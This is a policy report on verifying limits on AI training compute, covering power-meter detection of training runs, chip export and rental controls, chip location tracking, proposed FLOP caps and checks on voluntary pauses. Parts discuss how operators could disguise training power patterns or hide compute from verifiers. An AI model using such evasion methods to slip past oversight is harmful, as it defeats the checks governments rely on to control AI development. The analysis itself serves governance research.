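| Rahman and Tajdari | Chip's own counters | Nine Nvidia models, up to eight chips at once | 98.2% accuracy | Whoever runs the machine |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Probe on a power cable | One H200, 17 language models | 97% accuracy | Verifier |
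| Kimpson and colleagues | One meter for the site | Simulation | At least 96% detection, 1% false alarms | Verifier |
| Kimpson | Probe on a power cable | One H200, one small model | At least 99.9% detection | Verifier |

The chip's own counters suit a cloud provider that wants to know whether a customer is training a model. The provider runs the machines, so an ordinary customer cannot change the readings. Reading the counters also costs nothing extra.

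The readings are much less useful to a regulator monitoring a company that owns its chips, because the company controls the software that reports them. Rahman and Tajdari say their method would then need counters that the owner cannot alter, a secure way of sending the readings and proof that the monitoring software is genuine. Ansari notes that chip makers designed the existing counters for debugging, not to resist tampering. Ansari also cites an estimate that secure hardware would take 18 months to four years to develop, and about four more years to become common enough to be useful.

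A meter that the verifier owns and seals avoids this problem and could go into existing buildings. The verifier would still have to check that nobody had tampered with it and that it covered all the chips, including any that run on power generated on site. Gargiulo and Kulp add that their probe would require physical access and probably continuous on-site monitoring, which a company or a rival government might refuse.

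Fast probes could also expose confidential information. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research that used physical measurements to recover the design and weights of models, and even text from users. A site-wide meter that takes a few readings a second would reveal much less, so it seems a better first choice if it works.

### Can the meter show how much computing took place?

Legal thresholds depend on the number of operations, and recognising a training run does not show how many it used. A meter could still provide a rough check on an honest developer's report. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP over 90 days needs about 45 MW of H100s. If a developer reported 10²⁵ FLOP but the meter had recorded a training pattern at 45 MW for three months, officials would have reason to ask about the difference.

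Meter readings are much weaker evidence when an operator is trying to hide computing. The energy used per operation varies, for example with the number format and the data (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, 2026). If a legitimate job could have used between 70 and 100 MWh, a reading of 100 MWh would not show whether 30 MWh had gone to something else.

Calculations based on measurements of Nvidia's A100 show that power readings alone could, in the worst case, leave room for hidden work equal to 116 per cent of the machine's capacity. The figure can exceed 100 per cent because capacity is measured in the declared number format, and chips run faster in some others. It is an upper limit, so an operator might not be able to hide that much in practice. With the strictest extra checks considered, including repeating the declared work, the limit fell to 5.9 per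 cent.

At full speed, 100,000 H100s could perform about 7.8 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. If the 5.9 per cent figure also applied to them, the meter could not rule out about 4.6 × 10²⁵ hidden operations, more than four times the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

### Operators who hide the rhythm, and those who smooth it anyway

All four studies tested attempts to disguise training. Some lowered detection considerably, but the detectors still caught most of them, especially after learning from similar examples. Disguises usually slowed training or required extra compute. Gargiulo and Kulp's disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent. In small-scale tests by Kimpson and colleagues, the most effective disguise nearly doubled the compute needed for the same result, and their simulated detector still caught 87 per cent of such runs within a day.

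An overhead that high would discourage most companies, but a government that badly wanted to train a model in secret might accept it. The researchers could test only the disguises they thought of, and the overhead may differ for frontier models.

A more immediate problem seems to be that operators may remove the signal for good reasons. Sudden swings in demand can damage equipment and disturb the grid. According to *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (2026), the conditions for connecting to the grid may include limits on repeated swings. Ardestani and colleagues found that smoothing software completely removed the pulses in a large training cluster's power demand while reducing performance by less than 3 per cent.

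A safety regulator and a grid operator could therefore want opposite things from the same data centre. If a battery smooths the load, the regulator can put its meter between the battery and the chips, but this doesn't help if the chips themselves draw power evenly. An agreement that relied on power meters would have to set rules for smoothing, and the regulator would need another way to check what the chips were doing while smoothing was in use.

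### From test chips to frontier data centres

All four studies measured only Nvidia chips, and two used only one type. None tested Google's TPUs, Amazon's own chips or Huawei's, which power some of the world's largest AI sites. The model in Kimpson's test had 168 million parameters, whereas DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion. Rahman and Tajdari included training runs for models of up to 70 billion parameters, but never used more than eight chips at once.

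The simulation covers a much larger system but rests on assumptions. Kimpson and colleagues took their model of training power from *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025). Ko and Zhu based that model on published research and could not check it against measurements from a large AI data centre. Kimpson and colleagues built the model of inference themselves and have not compared it with real measurements. The 1 per cent false-alarm rate depends directly on the inference model, so it is the result that most needs testing at a working site.

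Some work other than training also draws power in a regular rhythm. Kimpson and colleagues mention servers that only read prompts, and large batches of inference such as those a company might run to evaluate a model. They also found that an A100's own power controls produced a cycle within the range the detector searches. A site may also have permission to fine-tune models or do small training runs. The detector would pick those up too, and the regulator would have to work out which run had caused the alarm.

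Training and inference may become harder to tell apart as methods change. In reinforcement learning, chips spend much of their time generating text, which is the same kind of work as answering customers. If separate chips generate the text and update the weights, most of the site could look like it is serving customers. None of the four studies tested reinforcement learning at the scale of a frontier developer. The detector for whole sites also relies on chips working in step, so it may miss newer training methods in which chips exchange results less often.

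## Could control of chips or electricity hold AI development to a limit?

Recognising a training run is most useful to someone who can prevent or stop it. Governments already decide who may buy advanced AI chips and which buildings may connect to the grid, and the United States has begun to restrict who may rent chips abroad. None of these rules limits how much computation a developer may use to train a model, but several groups have proposed international agreements that would.

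### Export controls on chips

American policy on selling chips to China changed several times in 2026. In January the Commerce Department began reviewing exports of Nvidia's H200 case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), sales to China could not exceed half the number shipped to American customers, and a third party in the United States had to test the chips. Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips, which include the GB200, remained off limits. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October, then stopped shipping them without giving a reason.

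China restricts imports of the H200 too, because it wants its companies to use domestic chips. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. The H200 does arithmetic as fast as the H100, so those chips equal more than half of the 1.1 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI had traced to Chinese buyers. A shortage of Nvidia chips in China is therefore partly China's own choice, so it isn't a reliable measure of how well American controls work.

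*5G CATS* (2026), a paper on preventing chip trafficking, notes that export controls govern sales but don't verify where chips end up. On 1 October, police arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, a server business in California. The indictment alleges that the company used false paperwork to send more than $300 million of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore. In such cases, investigators work out the route months or years later from shipping and payment records. A researcher quoted in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* says shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000. By the earlier conversions, 10,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in a month.

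The best public evidence of how export controls affect training is in the models' weights. At the start of training, software fills a model's weights with random numbers. The chip divides this work among its processing units, and the number of units affects which random number goes into which weight. Chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, have 132 units, and Blackwell chips have 148 or 152, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained using*. Traces of the starting numbers survive training. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, from November 2026, recovered them from published weights and searched for the hardware that would reproduce them.

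Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise* reports that six models released since April by DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group matched Nvidia's Blackwell chips, while earlier models from the same companies matched its Hopper chips. It also reports that the matching method correctly identified the hardware for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed it.

The match shows which kind of chip created the starting weights, so the same kind probably did the training. The method works only for models with published weights, and it cannot show where the chips were or whether anyone broke the law. Unemployment Labs estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro each needed thousands of Blackwell chips for two to three months, although The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026) notes that the researchers are not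 confident in their chip counts. A 75-day run on 5,000 chips, each 2.5 times as fast as an H100, would use about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, three times the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

The controls have evidently not stopped Chinese developers from using chips they are barred from importing, but they probably reduce how many large models those developers can train. Chinese buyers held only about 5 per cent of the AI computing capacity that Epoch AI counted worldwide, though that figure leaves out smuggled and rented chips. Nobody knows how much larger China's training runs would have been without the controls.

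### Checks on who rents chips

Until November, a Chinese company that could not buy the best chips could apparently rent them in a nearby country. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips as data centres there began to serve Chinese customers. A new American rule, in force since 19 November, restricts such rentals. The Commerce Department's export control agency says the rule is meant to keep companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions (BIS, 2026).

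Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will give companies headquartered in China or certain other countries more than a set amount of computing capacity. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. The Vanguard's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a calculation that this equals about 750 H100s. At 40 per cent utilisation, that many chips would take about four months to repeat the training of DeepSeek-V3. The rule is therefore far stricter than any compute threshold in AI safety laws, but it still allows enough capacity to train a fairly capable model.

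Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule counts data centres together if they share resources and workloads as a unified whole. Operators already serving customers covered by the rule have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is a qualifying American company.

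In effect, the rule makes foreign cloud providers check their customers. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), exporters should keep records of how a data centre investigates who owns or controls its customers. If the data centre will not supply this information, the exporter must resolve the problem before going ahead. These checks identify the customer but not what it trains. Ansari adds that a customer can divide its work among several providers. The rule on linked data centres would in principle catch a training run split this way, but only if somebody noticed the link.

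The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. BIS previously advised that selling computing capacity did not count as an export, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the agency had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed the legislation. BIS now maintains that such rentals have been illegal since 2023.

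It is too early to see any effect on training. Martin Lau, president of the Chinese technology company Tencent, said the rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. He is well placed to judge, but he was making a prediction and gave no figures.

### Checks on where chips are

Congress may soon pass the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to track exported chips. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that by 4 December, leaders of both chambers had agreed to include the act in the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but it had not yet voted on this one. The package also includes the AI Overwatch Act, which would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the Match Act,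 which would restrict chipmaking equipment.

The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. According to *US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO* (Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen, 2026), chipmakers would have to tell the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) says the bill would accept inspections, sworn statements from companies or signals from the chips.

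A signal-based check uses a chip's reply time to limit how far away it could be. A server at a known place sends a message, and the chip answers with a cryptographic proof of its identity. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means that the chip is at most 1,000 km away. Network delays can make a chip look further away than it is, but never closer. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that anyone who extracted the secret key used to prove the chip's identity could make another device answer in its place.

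In March the chip industry's trade association called the bill's requirements untested and potentially unworkable. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him that the company could meet them. Nvidia has not confirmed this, but on 30 November it announced that specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report a processor's location for government audits. This makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible.

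Tracking would make smuggling riskier, but it would not show who was using a chip or for what. The bill also would not let anyone switch off a smuggled chip. Foster plans to propose a stricter law next year that would require every advanced processor to verify a licence before connecting.

### Conditions on grid connection

Governments can also delay AI data centres by refusing or restricting grid connections, as Texas did when it paused new connections in August. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres would have to report their GPU imports and power use.

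No public evidence shows that a grid restriction has changed which models anyone trained. A developer that cannot connect in one place can build elsewhere, generate its own power or use existing sites. The largest known training runs also need only a small part of the leading developers' capacity. A long, nationwide refusal to connect new sites would eventually limit developers, but it would also affect everyone else who uses data centres.

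### Proposals for an agreed cap

A cap would instead prohibit training above a fixed amount of compute. MIRI has drafted an international agreement to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until they can do so safely. MIRI Technical Governance Team's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains the numbers in the draft:

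- Training above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal.
- Anyone planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to declare it and obtain approval. The governing body could monitor and pause it.
- People could keep using models from before the agreement, including larger ones, but could not add more than 10²³ FLOP of post-training.
- Governments could make exceptions, for example for safety tests, self-driving vehicles and medical technology.

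The ban would start well below today's frontier. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so it would have been illegal. Chinchilla, from 2022, would have needed approval. MIRI estimates that a run at the limit costs about a million dollars.

Koopmanschap and Barten compare the draft with three other proposals from 2025: *Building the Pause Button* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre. The last two columns of the table show what a developer would need to reach each ban's threshold in 90 days, based on the earlier conversions.

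| Proposal | Ban above | Licence or monitoring from | H100s needed | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | 320 | 0.45 MW |
| *Building the Pause Button* | 10²⁵ FLOP | None specified | 3,200 | 4.5 MW |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 320,000 | 450 MW |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 320,000 | 450 MW |

A ban at 10²⁷ FLOP would allow a training run twice the size of Grok 4's, the largest known. *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human*, which both propose this limit, rely more on licences, which a regulator could refuse for a run that looked dangerous. They also limit processing speed, to 10¹⁹ FLOP/s in *A Narrow Path* and 10²⁰ FLOP/s in *Keep the Future Human*. If those limits apply to a training cluster's peak speed, they allow about 10,000 and 100,000 H100s. At 40 per cent utilisation, the smaller cluster would need almost eight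 years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, so the speed limit in *A Narrow Path* would restrict training much more than the ban.

MIRI chose a lower number mainly because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would take. Scaling laws do not show at what point a model could carry out AI research by itself. MIRI thinks current models may already be close to some dangerous abilities. It compares continuing AI development with driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance.

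It also assumes that an agreement would take one or two years to come into force. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold a year, then two years from now 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what takes 9 × 10²⁴ today. This is a good reason to start with a lower cap than today's evidence alone would suggest, but it does not show that 10²⁴ is the right number. MIRI acknowledges the risk that its cap is too high or too low. A cap that is too low would rule out a great deal of useful AI.

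### Tracking, finding and checking chips

To enforce any of these caps, governments would have to track new chips from the factory, find existing chips, and check how known chips are used. Scher and Thiergart argue that tracking chips is better than searching for data centres. Distributed training can let many small sites work as one, while few companies make advanced chips.

Tracking new chips is feasible for now because production is concentrated. TSMC makes almost all advanced AI processors, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory and follow it through packaging to a monitored data centre. If a factory refused to cooperate, the parties could cut off its supply of equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this technically sufficient, but they set aside the legal and commercial obstacles and the question of how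 rival governments would check each other's enforcement.

Once inspectors know where a chip is, they can watch it with cameras and sensors. As a last resort, they can cut the power to the whole building and verify that it stays off. This works as well for small sites as for large ones, although watching more sites costs more.

A falling threshold hampers the search for existing chips most, because the other two tasks deal with chips that inspectors already know about. If negotiators began with a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP and cut it to a third each year to keep up with better algorithms, the power needed to reach it in 90 days would fall from 450 MW to 10 MW in about three and a half years, or in about two years if they cut it to a sixth each year. Satellites cannot reliably find data centres that use less than roughly 10 MW.

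A lower cap also makes small gaps in the records more serious. Reaching 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days would take about a third of the million or so H100-equivalents that may be untraceable, and those chips would have to be in one place or closely linked. Reaching 10²⁴ FLOP in the same time would take 320 chips, or about one in 3,000 of those that may be untraceable.

If governments tracked every new chip, the stock of hidden chips would stop growing, and it would shrink as old chips failed. Finding hidden chips would then be hardest at the start of the agreement. But better algorithms would make each remaining chip more useful to a violator, and for years this could outweigh the loss of the chips that failed.

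### Hardware that enforces a limit

Some proposals would build the limit into the hardware. Ansari describes a design in which small security blocks on a chip hold a usage allowance that runs down as the chip works. When the allowance reaches zero, the blocks disable essential circuits until the owner gets a new licence. Ten thousand of these blocks would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100's transistors. Another design puts a separate processor in a tamper-proof enclosure, where it monitors everything entering or leaving the AI chip. The separate processor is easier to protect, but it creates a single point of failure and might slow the chip down.

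The hardware mechanisms for enforcing a limit on AI development are not ready. Ansari assessed 20 of them and found that those a treaty would most need, such as meters inside the chip and cryptographic proof of what a developer trained, are the least developed. They could take five and a half to eight years to develop and become common, and by then chip manufacturing may be less concentrated.

Scher and Thiergart suggest a simpler option that could work with existing technology. Inspectors would let chips exchange data freely within small groups, for example of 128, but allow each group only a slow connection to the outside. A megabyte per second is enough to send text to customers, but at that speed a single exchange of updates for all of DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion parameters, at two bytes each, would take about 15 days. Developers could weaken the restriction by compressing the updates or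 exchanging them less often. The restriction also seems less effective against reinforcement learning, in which much of the work is generating text.

### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues propose several independent ways of checking an agreement, so that a cheat would have to defeat all of them. They consider only large-scale computing, defined as thousands of AI chips used for several months. Verifiers would have to confirm that each declared use was as described and that there was no undeclared computing in known or hidden data centres.

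| Layer | What it does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips record traces of their own activity | Buyers may not trust the manufacturer |
| Network taps | Devices compare the data passing between chips with declared work | The best versions need new hardware |
| Analog sensors | Meters estimate total computing, and verifiers rerun samples of declared work | Reruns need computers that both sides trust |
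| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations | Loyal employees may stay silent |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies in what staff tell them | Staff may lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, hacking and intercepted signals | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

The sensors would support a method called compute accounting. An operator keeps a register of what its chips did, and the verifier repeats a sample of the work to check the register. The verifier then subtracts the confirmed work from the total the chips could have done. For example, 10,000 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation could perform 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days. To rule out a hidden run of 10²⁴ operations, the operator would have to account for about 97 per cent of that total. If the cap were 10²⁷ operations, the site could not exceed it alone in 90 days,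 so the verifier would need to check only whether it was working with other sites.

Governments could start with the methods that rely on people, because these need no new technology. The US Senate has passed a bill that would pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the fines collected in chip-smuggling cases, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The bill still needed House approval. Such rewards seem likely to work better against a company than against a government that can imprison a whistleblower. Baker and colleagues expect that states could probably evade the chip-based and device-based layers until researchers make substantial progress. Six weak layers would also add up to less protection if the same government controlled the staff, the buildings and the chip factory.

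### Should a cap control chips or electricity?

Chips are a better target for a cap than electricity. Each chip can be individually identified, lasts for years and comes from one of a few factories. Electricity comes from many suppliers, and a megawatt-hour used by AI chips is no different from one used by refrigerators. Even a site that could reach MIRI's limit in 90 days needs only about as much power as a large hotel.

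A fixed limit on electricity would also allow more computing each year as chips became more efficient. If chips continue to do 40 per cent more computing per megawatt each year, a site with the same power limit could do more than five times as much computing after five years. A limit set in FLOP avoids this, though better algorithms would weaken both kinds of limit.

A limit on electricity would burden the United States more than China, because American companies are more often short of power. But a limit on advanced chips would fall harder on China in the short term, because it is short of them. Negotiators would probably have to agree on a limit for total computing that applied to both countries, whichever chips supplied it.

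Electricity is still useful for enforcement. Inspectors can confirm that a building has no power much more easily than they can confirm what its chips are computing, and power can be restored without lasting damage. They would need to seal on-site generators and batteries as well as the grid connection.

### How could outsiders confirm a pause?

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same, according to the news agency ANI.

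OpenAI and Anthropic had also paused some of their own training. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning aimed at deployment, and a longer hold, until 28 August, on its largest planned run. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a pause of several weeks in higher-risk reinforcement learning. In September OpenAI announced a broader pause in training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India.

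Outsiders could not have confirmed any of this from electricity use. A company that pauses one kind of training can give the chips to customers or to another project, so the site draws just as much power. Even frequent meter readings might not distinguish reinforcement learning from serving customers. An annual survey or a new satellite image would not help detect a two-week pause.

To verify such a pause, an outside evaluator would first need a precise definition of which models and kinds of training had to stop. The evaluator would then need a list of all the chips the company used, including rented ones, and a record of the work those chips did. At the start and end of the pause, the company could also supply a cryptographic fingerprint of the paused model, a short code that changes if any weight changes. Matching codes would show that this copy had not changed, but the company could still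 have trained another copy.

The accounting would have to be very precise. On Epoch AI's estimate for December 2025, OpenAI's chips could perform about 8 × 10²⁶ operations in two weeks at 40 per cent utilisation. If 1 per cent of those operations were unaccounted for, that would be enough for a run of 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An evaluator who could read the company's job records and question its engineers would have a much better chance of detecting such a run than anyone measuring from outside. Embedded evaluators are therefore the most useful of Amodei's three steps for voluntary pauses, provided that they can see all the company's computing and report what they find.

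A limit on the pace of AI development would be harder to verify than a complete halt. If companies agreed to at most double their training compute each year, for example, they could obey the limit and still progress quickly through better methods. Evaluators would need to track total research compute and test the resulting models, as well as count the FLOP in the largest training run.

### Objections to a cap

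Critics can reasonably say that a low cap would prevent a lot of harmless and valuable work. MIRI's exceptions would help, but officials would have to decide whether a large medical model was really only medical. MIRI would also monitor clusters of more than 16 H100s, the number in two ordinary AI servers, which could bring university laboratories under international supervision. MIRI concedes that clusters of that size probably cannot be monitored reliably. Baker and colleagues would avoid this burden by overseeing only thousands of chips, but their approach would miss small violations. A higher cap does less harm but also offers less protection, because it allows more AI development.

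A body with the power to approve training runs or disable chips could abuse that power by favouring the companies of its most influential members or spying on rivals. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action and limiting inspections to large-scale computing. If the verification system also used devices that can only observe, nobody could shut down a country's computers by hacking it, but enforcement would be slower.

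Governments may refuse to let inspectors near military or intelligence computers. Methods that protect confidential information could limit what inspectors learn. For example, a chip could prove which country it was in without revealing the building. Verifiers could also rerun sensitive work on computers that both sides had secured, but such computers do not yet exist for this purpose. Ansari argues that equipment has to reveal tampering, as in nuclear inspections, but need not make it impossible. Baker and colleagues add that an agreement could treat refusal to cooperate as itself a violation. The other parties would then know that something was wrong, but would still have to decide how to respond.

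Countries that stayed out of the agreement would be a serious problem only if they could obtain enough chips. Members could refuse to sell them chips or chipmaking equipment, or to rent them computing. Scher and Thiergart note that export controls reduce the number of governments that must take part, because they concentrate computing in fewer countries. Such refusals would work against a country that imports all its AI chips, but not against China, where Huawei already supplies large AI sites with its own chips. A cap without China would leave one of the strongest competitors unrestricted. Recent smuggling cases also show how difficult it is to keep even imported chips out of a country.

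The hardest problem is progress that needs little compute. MIRI therefore proposes restricting research into better algorithms and allowing monitored training runs to use only methods that existed before the agreement. Governments would find this much harder to enforce than a rule about chips, because a new method can be a few pages of text. The best reply is that a cap would also slow research, by an unknown amount, because developers often need large experiments to discover and test important improvements. If algorithms still became three times as efficient each year, a cap fixed at 10²⁴ FLOP would after three years allow models that would take 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train today, slightly more than GPT-4 took. At sixfold a year the equivalent would be 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and at sixteenfold about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, eight times the largest known run.
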